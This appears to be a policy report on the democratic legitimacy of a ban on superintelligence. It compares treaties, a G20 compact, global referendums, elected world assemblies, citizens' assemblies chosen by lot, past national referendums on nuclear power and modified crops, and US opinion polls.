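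In March 2005, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members not voting. The supporters made up 71% of those voting for or against, but only 44% of the membership. Britain said it would continue to allow cloning research. Governments agreed on banning the cloning of babies, but they ended up with no binding rule even on that because some of them insisted on a broader ban. A treaty on superintelligence could fail in the same way if its sponsors tried to include ordinary advanced AI, or insisted on a permanent ban when many governments would accept a conditional one.

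### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking a much weaker agreement. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

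None of these aims would ban superintelligence. A rule that humans must keep control would exclude a system that nobody could control, but it would allow one that its developers had shown to be controllable. The Compact would therefore be closer to a conditional prohibition than to a permanent ban, if governments made it binding. G20 leaders normally issue joint declarations, which have no legal force. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so for now British voters would have no domestic ban if the talks failed.

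The G20 would give the Compact a broader base than a deal between two powers, because its 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union cover nearly four fifths of the world's people. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but the members include China and Saudi Arabia, whose people cannot vote their governments out. Britain could exclude such governments to make the Compact more democratic, but an agreement without China would not stop Chinese companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both China and the United States on board.

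## A global referendum

In a worldwide referendum, people would decide on a ban themselves instead of leaving it to governments that many of them never chose. Every adult would have one vote, and the losers could see that nobody else's vote had counted for more than theirs. A referendum can also separate a ban from a party's other policies, so a voter who wanted cheaper health care would not have to support a party that also wanted a ban they opposed.

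A global referendum could also resolve an objection that a treaty would not. If the United States and China agreed on a ban and pressed Brazil to obey it, a Brazilian researcher could object that foreign governments had imposed it on her. If the ban had passed in a fair world vote instead, she could object only that she had been outvoted.

A global referendum would have no force under international law, so governments would have to promise beforehand to carry out the result. Nobody has made detailed plans for one on AI. *We Did Not Consent*, an online petition, asks national and global institutions for "referendum-style processes" on whether and how to pursue artificial general intelligence. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, invites readers to vote on AI policy at a website called YouCongress, but its voters are self-selected, like the signatories of a petition.

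### Running a vote in every country

A world vote would need an electoral roll of nearly six billion adults. The closest model is India, where about 640 million people voted over 44 days in 2024, at more than a million polling stations. The American law professors Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss think if parliamentary democracy works in India, it should work for the world, according to the UNPA Campaign's *OpEd in the Times of India argues for a global parliament* (2012). India shows that size alone is no obstacle, but it has one election commission and one supreme court, whereas a world vote would rely on nearly 200 governments to list their own citizens. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity. A government could also leave its opponents off the roll.

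The United Nations would be the obvious body to run the vote. In 1999, it registered about 450,000 people in East Timor, then under Indonesian rule, and asked whether they wanted to remain in Indonesia with more autonomy. Almost 99% voted, and 78.5% said no, which led to independence. Indonesia had agreed to the vote, yet militias backed by its army killed more than a thousand people that year. For a world referendum, the UN would need every government to agree, including those that expected to lose.

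Activists can sometimes hold a vote without government permission. In 2014, university pollsters in Hong Kong ran an unofficial referendum, online and at polling stations, on how to elect the city's leader. About 780,000 people took part, but Beijing adopted none of the three proposals on the ballot. The organizers could campaign openly because Hong Kong still had a fairly free press. They could not have done so in mainland China.

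A fair vote also requires that both sides can campaign. V-Dem estimates that more than 70% of people live under autocratic governments. Many of these governments control the news and jail their critics. If one of them reported that 95% of its people favoured a ban, nobody could tell what they really thought. Counting the result would let the government vote on its people's behalf, but leaving it out would exclude some of the people who most need a direct say. Leaving it out seems more honest, but the vote would no longer be global.

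Requiring a minimum turnout would let governments block the vote. In 2008, 91% of Lithuanians who voted wanted to keep the Ignalina nuclear plant open for longer, but the referendum failed because turnout was 48%, just below the 50% that the law required. China and India have just over a third of the world's people. If both refused to hold a world referendum, 70% turnout everywhere else would still leave worldwide turnout below 50%.

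Somebody would also have to write the question. The web page *Should we build ASI* imagines a global vote in which experts expect a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction. Many people would dispute those odds, and a ballot paper that stated them would favour one side. Whether the question proposed building superintelligence or banning it could also decide a close vote. On the web page, superintelligence "only gets built if the majority of people vote yes", so a tie would prevent it, whereas a tie in a referendum on a ban would let companies carry on.

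Voters can also misread a question. In 1979, the Swiss voted on an initiative to let people living near a planned nuclear plant reject it. It lost by 51.2% to 48.8%. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, about 15% of the No voters in a survey thought they had voted against building nuclear plants. If the survey was accurate and no Yes voters made the opposite mistake, the initiative would have won about 56% of the vote had everyone understood it. A question about superintelligence would be harder to understand, especially in translation. Organizers could test the wording on voters first, or ask a citizens' assembly to examine the issue, as Ireland has done before some referendums.

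### An elected world assembly

An assembly elected by the world's people could write the referendum question or vote on a ban itself. Falk and Strauss (2000), in *On the Creation of a Global Peoples Assembly*, proposed an assembly whose members would represent people instead of governments. Strauss and Falk (2024) still think it would make global decisions fairer and subject them to democratic checks. They argue that because the assembly's authority would come from voters, it could challenge the rule that states are bound only by laws they have accepted. If Strauss and Falk are right, the assembly could claim authority over a country that refused to sign a ban.

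Falk and Strauss have suggested several ways to begin. *Overcoming the Dysfunction of the Bifurcated Global System* (Strauss 2002) describes an assembly of civil society groups that would later become an elected one. A few willing states could instead set up an elected assembly by treaty and persuade others to join, or civil society groups could organize the elections themselves with some governments' help. Each would be easier than persuading every government at once. But an assembly that began with 20 democracies would have no better claim to ban superintelligence in China than those democracies' parliaments do.

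In *Debating Cosmopolitics*, Falk and Strauss explain that they deliberately avoided a detailed blueprint, partly to encourage debate. Their proposal leaves open how many seats each country would have, which could decide whether a ban passed.

The Campaign for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly, launched in 2007, proposes a more modest assembly that could start as an advisory body of members of national parliaments, with direct elections later. By December 2025, more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries had endorsed the campaign. *World Parliamentary Assembly* similarly proposes an interim advisory body that would act as a second chamber beside the UN General Assembly. As advisory bodies, both could debate a ban and publicize objections that diplomats had ignored, but they could not authorize it.

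In *Globalization's Democratic Deficit* (2001), the political scientist Joseph Nye objected to a global parliament. He argued that minorities accept defeat when they feel part of a larger community, and that there is little sign of such a community worldwide. He thought people in small democracies would not want more than two billion Chinese and Indians to keep outvoting them. Robert Dahl doubted in 1999 that any international organization could be democratic, because citizens struggle to control even their own country's foreign policy.

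Nye's worry about numbers depends on people voting as national blocs. Members of the European Parliament mostly vote with their party, not their country, and people within each country would probably disagree about superintelligence. His point about community is harder to answer. Strauss and Falk concede that their parliament would have to struggle to keep a reputation for independence and legitimacy.

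### Counting people and counting countries

Suppose 100 countries hold a referendum on a permanent ban, and all the countries in each row of this table vote the same way. The figures are invented.

| Countries | Votes cast (millions) | Votes for the ban (millions) | Share for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 very large | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 9 large | 1,200 | 660 | 55% |
| 30 medium-sized | 1,000 | 520 | 52% |
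| 60 small | 800 | 280 | 35% |
| All 100 | 4,000 | 2,260 | 56.5% |

The ban wins 56.5% of the voters but only 40 of the 100 countries. Its supporters could say that countries with a fifth of the voters had no right to block it, while its opponents could say that most nations had rejected it. The result also depends on the very large country. Without its votes, the ban would have 1,460 million of 3,000 million, or 48.7%, so if its government had invented its figures, that government would have decided the matter for everyone.

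Switzerland handles the conflict between counting people and counting places by requiring a double majority to change its constitution: a majority of all voters, and a majority of voters in most of the cantons, or states. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, so a change needs 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. The rule dates from 1848, the year after a short civil war, and it reassured the smaller, mostly Catholic cantons that the larger Protestant ones could not rewrite the constitution alone. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported making Swiss companies liable for harm they caused abroad, but the proposal failed because it won only 8.5 cantonal votes.

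A worldwide double majority would stop a few giant countries from imposing a ban on everyone else, and many small ones from imposing it without the support of most of the world's people. But countries vary in population much more than cantons do. Zurich has about 40 times as many people as Uri, and each has one cantonal vote. In a world referendum, the 97 least populous members of the UN, with about 3% of the world's people, could block a ban.

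Another proposal, the Binding Triad, would make General Assembly resolutions binding if the countries in favour made up a majority of UN members, held a majority of the world's population and paid a majority of the UN budget. This would give both large and small countries some protection, but the budget test would give rich countries extra power, and governments would still vote on their people's behalf.

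Requiring a double majority also favors opponents of a ban. If the ban in the table failed, companies could keep trying to build superintelligence even though most voters wanted to stop them. A fairer rule would require a double majority for either permanent choice and keep a temporary halt in place until one side reached that threshold.

### National votes on nuclear power and modified crops

No country has held a national referendum on superintelligence, but several have voted on other technologies that many people thought dangerous.

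| Referendum | Question | Result | Turnout | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Whether to approve a law allowing nuclear power | 50.5% against | 64% | Ban still in force |
| Sweden, 1980 | How to phase out nuclear power | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% for the three options | 76% | Phase-out abandoned, new reactors planned |
| Italy, 1987 | Whether to repeal three provisions that supported nuclear power | About 80% for repeal on the main question | 65% | No plants operating, but a law prepares for their return |
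| Italy, 2011 | Whether to repeal provisions allowing new nuclear plants | 94% for repeal | 55% | As above |
| Switzerland, 2005 | Whether to keep genetically modified organisms out of farming for five years | 55.7% for | 42% | Extended to the end of 2030 |

Austria had already built its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when voters rejected it by about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against the plant to get rid of him. He stayed, and the following month parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for energy supply (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1978). The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended most attempts to reverse the decision. In 1999, parliament put a ban into the constitution, so lifting it now takes a two-thirds vote.

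Austrian politicians still defend the ban. According to Kronen Zeitung's *Hofer fordert Änderung des Atomsperrgesetzes* (2026), Norbert Hofer, a Freedom Party politician who now speaks for an energy technology company, called for a change to the 1978 law on 1 December 2026. His party, the FPÖ (2026), replied the same day that this was his private opinion and that the party would not try to weaken the law.

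In Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, voters could not choose to keep it permanently. Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official record, gives the wording of all three options. The first two, which had the same text on the front of the ballot paper, would have phased out nuclear power as fast as jobs and prosperity allowed and permitted up to twelve reactors in the meantime. The second added other policies on the back, including public ownership of nuclear plants. The third would have closed the six working reactors within ten years. Blank ballots made up 3.3% of those cast.

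The first two options together had 58% of the vote, yet the third came within 22,433 votes of first place. Similarly, if a global referendum offered one permanent ban and two versions of a ban that would last until superintelligence was safe, supporters of a conditional ban could split their vote, and the permanent ban could come first with only minority support.

The Swedish referendum was advisory, but parliament followed it by setting 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. The government closed the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005, but in 2010 parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. *Ännu ett kärnkraftsval* (Holmberg, 2023) found that support for using nuclear power in the long term rose 14 points in one year, to 54% in 2022. In June 2026, the government decided to take a 60% stake in a company that plans three new reactors (World Nuclear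 News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). In November, the parties forming Sweden's next government agreed to keep the focus on nuclear power (Cunnane, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, 2026).

In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted to repeal the government's power to choose nuclear plant sites when regions failed to, payments to towns that hosted plants, and permission for the national electricity company to join nuclear projects abroad. Voters were not asked directly whether to ban nuclear power, but politicians took the result as a rejection of it and had closed the remaining plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, and voters stopped it in a referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster.

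The Italian parliament has now voted to return to nuclear power. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum*, links the new law to the plants that closed after the 1987 vote. The Senate passed it on 23 September 2026 by 81 votes to 51, with 7 abstentions. The law gives the government 12 months to write the rules but doesn't itself authorize any plants, and the energy minister hopes the first could open in 2033 or 2034, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026).

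A majority of Swiss voters, including a majority in every canton, approved a ban on genetically modified crops. The ban was due to end after five years, but parliament has extended it several times.

How much a country had to give up is a better explanation for which bans lasted than the size of the majority. Austria's ban passed by the narrowest margin and has lasted 48 years, while Italy's passed with 94% of the vote and parliament began to undo it after 15 years. Austria had no working reactors to close and gets most of its electricity from rivers. Few Swiss farmers wanted modified crops, and shoppers hardly missed them. Sweden, by contrast, came to rely on nuclear power for almost half its electricity, and many Italian politicians now see it as a way to make energy cheaper and more secure. Political support mattered too, since Austria's parties kept defending the ban long after the vote.

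These are only five votes in four European countries, one of which voted on crops, so they are weak evidence about a worldwide ban. Still, a ban on superintelligence might be fairly easy to keep at first, because nobody would have to give up anything they already had. It would become harder to keep if people came to believe it was denying them cures or higher incomes.

Voters who approve a ban can also decide whether to end it. In 2017, the Swiss approved a law that forbade new nuclear plants. Parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026, but voters will make the final decision, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Sweden's parliament abandoned its nuclear phase-out without a second referendum. The Swiss approach gives a change of policy the same authority as the original decision, and a global referendum could do the same if its underlying treaty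 allowed for another vote.

### American votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments.

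These were direct votes on something the AI industry needs, but not on superintelligence. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters worried about water, noise and pressure on the electricity grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists AI's economic impact among voters' concerns. But someone who voted for the outright ban in Piqua, Ohio, could be happy for a company to train the same AI in Texas, and someone who feared superintelligence might still vote for a local data centre because it would bring in taxes. Data centres also do much ordinary work, such as storing photographs and processing payments.

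A measure in Grove City, Ohio, is closer to what some opponents of superintelligence want. Developers there must now win a local vote before building any project that would cover more than 50 acres or exceed set limits on electricity and water use. A similar rule for superintelligence would require its builders to seek permission from the whole world.

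## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

Most voters in a world referendum would have little time to study superintelligence. A citizens' assembly gives that time to a small group of ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. The OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, has documented nearly 600 such deliberations over 20 years (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). No assembly seems to have considered a ban on superintelligence, but one in Switzerland has discussed AI in general, and two others have drawn their members from around the world.

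### The Swiss assembly on AI

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how the organizers filled the seats. Switzerland's statistical office picked 7,000 addresses at random in the French-speaking part of the country. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 said they were willing to attend for four days. The organizers chose 40 of those 177.

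Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers, so a simple random draw would have selected too many of them. The organizers therefore set targets for age, sex, education and political leaning, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close to the targets as possible. This stratified draw reduced the share of graduates to 37.5%.

Stratification corrects only for the traits organizers measure. About one in 40 people who received a letter volunteered, and they may have been unusually interested in AI or worried about it. Organizers of an assembly on superintelligence could also set targets for opinions about a ban, but they would first need a reliable survey of public opinion on it.

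On the first weekend, the Swiss members heard from an AI researcher, a technology policy specialist and two members of parliament. They questioned the experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five issues, drafted proposals in small groups and edited the wording together, voting where they disagreed. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, long-term research funding, a label for work made by humans and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

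None of the proposals would ban superintelligence. In their preamble, the members called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, which was the closest they came to a ban. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had said they were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. But the members chose their own issues, and nobody asked them to vote on a ban. The proposals don't bind the Swiss government, and the organizers describe them as a basis for further work.

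### Two global assemblies

In 2021, a group of civil society organizations held the first Global Assembly, on the climate and ecological crisis. A computer picked 100 points on a map, favoring densely populated places. An organization near each point recruited four to six candidates, and a second draw chose one of them. The 100 members came from 49 countries and territories, with 18 each from China and India. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and most used interpreters. They wrote a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference. According to the Global Assembly, 98 members finished.

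Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, found that the assembly's selection was less random than it looked. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and candidates, but some recruiters put forward friends, colleagues or people from their language classes. Covid rules had prevented some recruiters from knocking on doors, and one in Latin America said stopping strangers in the street was too dangerous. Recruiters in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach people at random about a political event.

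That last difficulty would be worse for an assembly on superintelligence. China would have about 18 seats in 100, and its government would care much more about a vote to ban a technology it was developing than about a declaration on the climate. It could pressure the recruiters or the members.

The 2021 assembly had little effect on governments. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of COP26, Alok Sharma, endorsed it, and its organizers spoke at five events inside the conference. But no government had promised to respond to the declaration, and Curato and colleagues agree with the organizers that its influence on the conference was modest.

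Its successor has closer ties to the UN climate talks. Brazil planned to launch a permanent assembly at COP30, which it hosted in November 2025, and to invite the assembly to report to COP31 a year later, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's event notice *People in the Lead*. The first group, on food and climate change, met between January and March 2026. Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* records 105 members from 60 countries and territories, and Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes 14 three-hour online sessions.

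The group agreed on 22 recommendations, including a phase-down of industrial animal farming. Rich Wilson, one of the organizers, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that at least 85% of members supported each one. That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but the lottery slightly favoured poorer countries and places vulnerable to climate change. This makes sense if the aim is to hear from the people with most to lose, but a body that claimed a mandate from everyone would need to give each person the same chance of a seat.

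Assemblies cost much less than a worldwide vote would. France budgeted about €5.4 million for its 150-person climate convention of 2019 and 2020. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

### What 100 people can represent

Suppose 60% of humanity favours a ban and organizers choose 100 people at random. The panel will start with a majority in favour about 97% of the time, but with a two-thirds majority only about 9% of the time. The table gives the chances for other levels of support and for a panel of 1,000. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* says the organizers of the 2021 assembly hoped to reach that size one day.

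| Share of humanity in favour | Majority on a panel of 100 | Two thirds on a panel of 100 | Majority on a panel of 1,000 | Two thirds on a panel of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 62% | 0.2% | 89% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 97% | 9% | Almost 100% | Less than 0.01% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | 78% | Almost 100% | 99% |

A panel of 100 is a fairly good guide to which side is ahead, unless the world is almost evenly divided. If 52% of people supported the ban, more than a third of panels would start without a majority for it. Larger panels reduce this error, but not the bias introduced when people refuse to take part or recruiters ask their friends.

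Small groups often have no member on a panel chosen by lot. A group with 1% of the world's people, about 83 million or roughly the population of Germany, would have no member on a panel of 100 about 37% of the time. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and would suffer badly if a ban ended demand for them, but it has only about 0.3% of the world's people and would have no member about three times in four. The 2021 draw missed Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. On a panel of 1,000, a group of 83 million would almost always have a member, though Taiwan would usually have only two or three.

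### Witnesses and changes of mind

The members of an assembly rely heavily on the people who decide what they hear. In 2021, a committee of nine experts helped choose the witnesses, write the briefing materials and set the assembly's question. It decided to concentrate on what could be done within five years. Curato and colleagues suspect that this is why the members heard little about more radical ideas, such as giving up economic growth. Nobody denied climate change in the discussions they studied, though 32 of the 100 members had said beforehand that it was not a global crisis.

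A five-year limit would badly distort a discussion of superintelligence, because it would leave out most of the difference between a permanent ban and a pause. Choosing witnesses would be just as hard. If half of them thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, its developers would complain that the panel had heard an extreme view. If the witnesses reflected the range of opinion inside AI companies, supporters of a ban would complain that the companies had picked the panel's evidence.

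Members can correct some of this by questioning witnesses and asking to hear from others. They had few chances to do so in 2021, when most testimony came as recorded videos. Many members saw the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers.

The Swiss assembly had a possible conflict of interest. The EPFL AI Center organized it, helped pay for it and supplied its main expert, and one of the proposals says EPFL should receive lasting funds for AI research. The members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is somewhat reassuring, but people can't easily tell that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a similar worry about deliberations that organizations commission to oversee themselves. Meta, for example, ran forums for about 6,000 people on bullying in its virtual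 worlds. An AI company or a pro-ban group that paid for an assembly on superintelligence would face the same suspicion.

The choice of witnesses matters because deliberation often changes people's minds. The best evidence comes from deliberative polls, which the American political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Randomly chosen people answer a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. In eight such polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In a 2019 deliberative poll of 523 American voters, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Opinions in a comparison group that stayed at home changed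 much less.

In 2017, South Korea's government used a similar method to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. It surveyed a panel of 471 citizens, and at first 37% wanted to finish them, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. After a month of study and a final weekend together, 59.5% wanted to finish them, and the government resumed construction. But 53% of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Members of a panel on superintelligence might similarly want to stop a current project without wanting a permanent ban.

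These results are not enough to predict which way a panel on superintelligence would move. The Swiss members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. At the 2026 food assembly, support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points, a rise Wilson attributes to time and evidence. He may be right, but slanted evidence might have moved a panel just as far. Organizers could test this by running several panels at once with different witnesses. A conclusion they all reached would be much harder to dismiss.

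### Representation or blind trust

Suppose a global panel starts with 60 members in favour of a permanent ban and, after two months of evidence, votes 70 to 30 against it. Most people outside the panel still want the ban. Hélène Landemore and Cristina Lafont disagree about whether the panel could decide for them.

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that people can be represented democratically without elections. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, whereas elections favour people who are rich, well connected or good at campaigning. Members chosen by lot also resemble the population more closely than politicians do. On this view, the panel's change of mind is a reason to listen to it, because its members have done the thinking that others would have done given the time. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the pro-assembly organization DemocracyNext,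 says on the podcast Denizen that members don't have to raise campaign money or worry about re-election.

Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, replies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a panel resembles the public only until it starts work. By the end, its members know and believe things that other people don't. If the panel's decision were binding, everyone else would have to obey it without having heard the evidence or being able to vote the members out. Lafont calls this blind deference, and thinks deferring blindly to 100 ordinary people is no more democratic than deferring blindly to experts. She would let assemblies challenge governments and inform public debate, but not make the final decision.

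People defer to juries, but a jury decides one case under a law that the public could have changed. They also defer to elected legislators, whom they can replace. A panel that permanently banned superintelligence would make the law itself and then disband. Lafont's objection seems decisive against such a panel. It is weaker against a panel that imposed a temporary halt, because other people could hear its reasons and reject them later.

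Landemore's best answer is that people could authorize the procedure in advance. If the world's voters had agreed to let a panel decide, even those who disliked the result would have had a say in how it was reached. But that would require a world referendum, and organizers who could hold one might as well ask voters about the ban directly. The equal chance of a seat is also tiny: with 100 members and about six billion adults, it is one in 60 million. (A single vote in a world referendum would hardly ever change the result either, but every voter would at least have answered the question.)

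### Ireland's compromise

Ireland uses citizens' assemblies without asking other people to defer to them. An assembly recommends a change to the constitution, parliament decides whether to propose it and words the question, and the people vote. In 2013, 79% of a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians supported same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it two years later. In 2017, 64% of those voting in an assembly of citizens supported making abortion lawful whatever the reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's recommendations for several months and proposed allowing this up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. In 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitution's near-total ban.

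Irish voters sometimes reject proposals that began in assemblies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% rejected another idea from the same convention, a lower minimum age for presidents. In 2024 they rejected an amendment on care work by almost three to one. An assembly had wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Some people who wanted the assembly's version voted against the government's.

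The amendment on care work shows the risk of letting parliament word the question. If an assembly recommended banning superintelligence until it was safe, a government could put a permanent ban to the vote instead, because it preferred one or expected voters to reject it. The law could require a government to use the assembly's wording or publish its reasons for changing it, so that voters would know what the assembly had recommended.

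The Irish method answers most of Lafont's objection, because the panel's members can explain their reasoning and everyone else can still reject its recommendation. It would work for a national ban in a country that holds referendums. At the global level, there is no parliament to word the question and no established way to hold the vote. A treaty could partly make up for this by requiring each member country to put a global assembly's recommendation to its own voters, but people in countries that refused to join would still have no say.

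### A global assembly on AI, or local ones

Proposals for a global assembly on AI date back to at least 2023. Landemore and colleagues wanted the United Nations to commission one that would agree on the limits of AI and write a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies worked out specific policies. Former members of other assemblies would help run it. In early 2026, Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* called for members to be chosen by lot and to serve no more than two or three years.

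Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, published five possible designs in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the first, regional panels would comment on scientific reports or on the agenda of an AI summit and send delegates to the summit. The second would combine an independent global assembly chosen by lot with community assemblies that anyone could organize. In the third, partners in many countries would hold local dialogues to a common plan, and a global report would combine the results, according to Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). The fourth would use technology to gather views from large numbers of people, much as Taiwan has used the platform Pol.is to find agreement on subjects such as Uber. The fifth would add AI to deliberations on other topics.

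Only the independent assembly would let a single group of people from around the world vote on a ban after hearing the same evidence. Local dialogues might be more informative, though. If panels in Kenya, Brazil and South Korea heard different witnesses and all supported a conditional ban, their agreement would be better evidence of what people think on reflection than one panel's vote. The regional panels could reach governments most easily because their delegates would be at the summit. None of the five designs would oblige a government to do anything.

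In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of the research group GovLab, and Chwalisz object that no global authority has the "teeth" to carry out a global assembly's recommendations. They also think such assemblies produce vague statements. One of the seven statements in the 2021 declaration was that governments and people must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement on climate change. They would therefore rather spend the money on assemblies for cities, regions and the European Union, where members know the local conditions and an existing authority can act on what they say.

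Their criticism of the 2021 declaration as vague is fair, but assemblies can make specific recommendations. The food assembly asked for at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices, and a yes-or-no vote on a ban would be more specific still. Their alternative suits decisions on which cities can reasonably differ, such as whether hospitals or schools should use AI. Superintelligence is not such a decision, because an assembly in Lyon can't stop a laboratory in California, and Lyon would not be safe from what the laboratory built.

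Their stronger point, about authority, is a reason to start with national assemblies in the countries where companies are trying to build superintelligence, since those governments could act on a recommendation. The public may need persuading. A British petition for a national assembly on AI, whose recommendations would have bound the government, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

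An assembly also needs a question its members can answer. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that ordinary people are well placed to judge what a society values, how much risk it should accept and whether institutions have behaved properly. They are badly placed to diagnose a technical failure or respond to an emergency, though they could set limits beforehand on what officials may do during an emergency. An assembly on superintelligence could therefore decide what chance of extinction, if any, would be worth taking for new cures. It would still have to ask specialists for an estimate of that chance, and specialists disagree about how large it is.

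## Majority support in opinion polls

A pollster can survey 2,000 people about superintelligence in a week, for far less than a citizens' assembly or a referendum would cost. Campaigners for a ban often cite the results as evidence that the public agrees with them. Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast and needs stricter rules, but far fewer choose a permanent ban when also offered a milder option. Hardly any polls have asked people in other countries about superintelligence.

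### What pollsters asked Americans

The best-known poll was released by the Future of Life Institute with its Statement on Superintelligence. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. The institute's headline figure of 64% combined the 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop such systems with the 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first.

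The institute also announced that only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In the polling firm's report, 16% favoured continuing to develop superhuman AI under current conditions. The 16% seems to include people who would leave the matter to normal business processes, so the 5% probably counts only those who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Both figures are small, but the one the institute publicized makes its opponents seem fewer.

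On 9 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. But the question combined the bill's temporary pause with its permanent ban, as the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders did, so the result does not measure support for the ban alone. The 68% could include, for example, 30% who wanted a permanent ban and 38% who wanted only the pause but would accept the ban to get it.

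Two other polls that month found much less support for stopping AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety.

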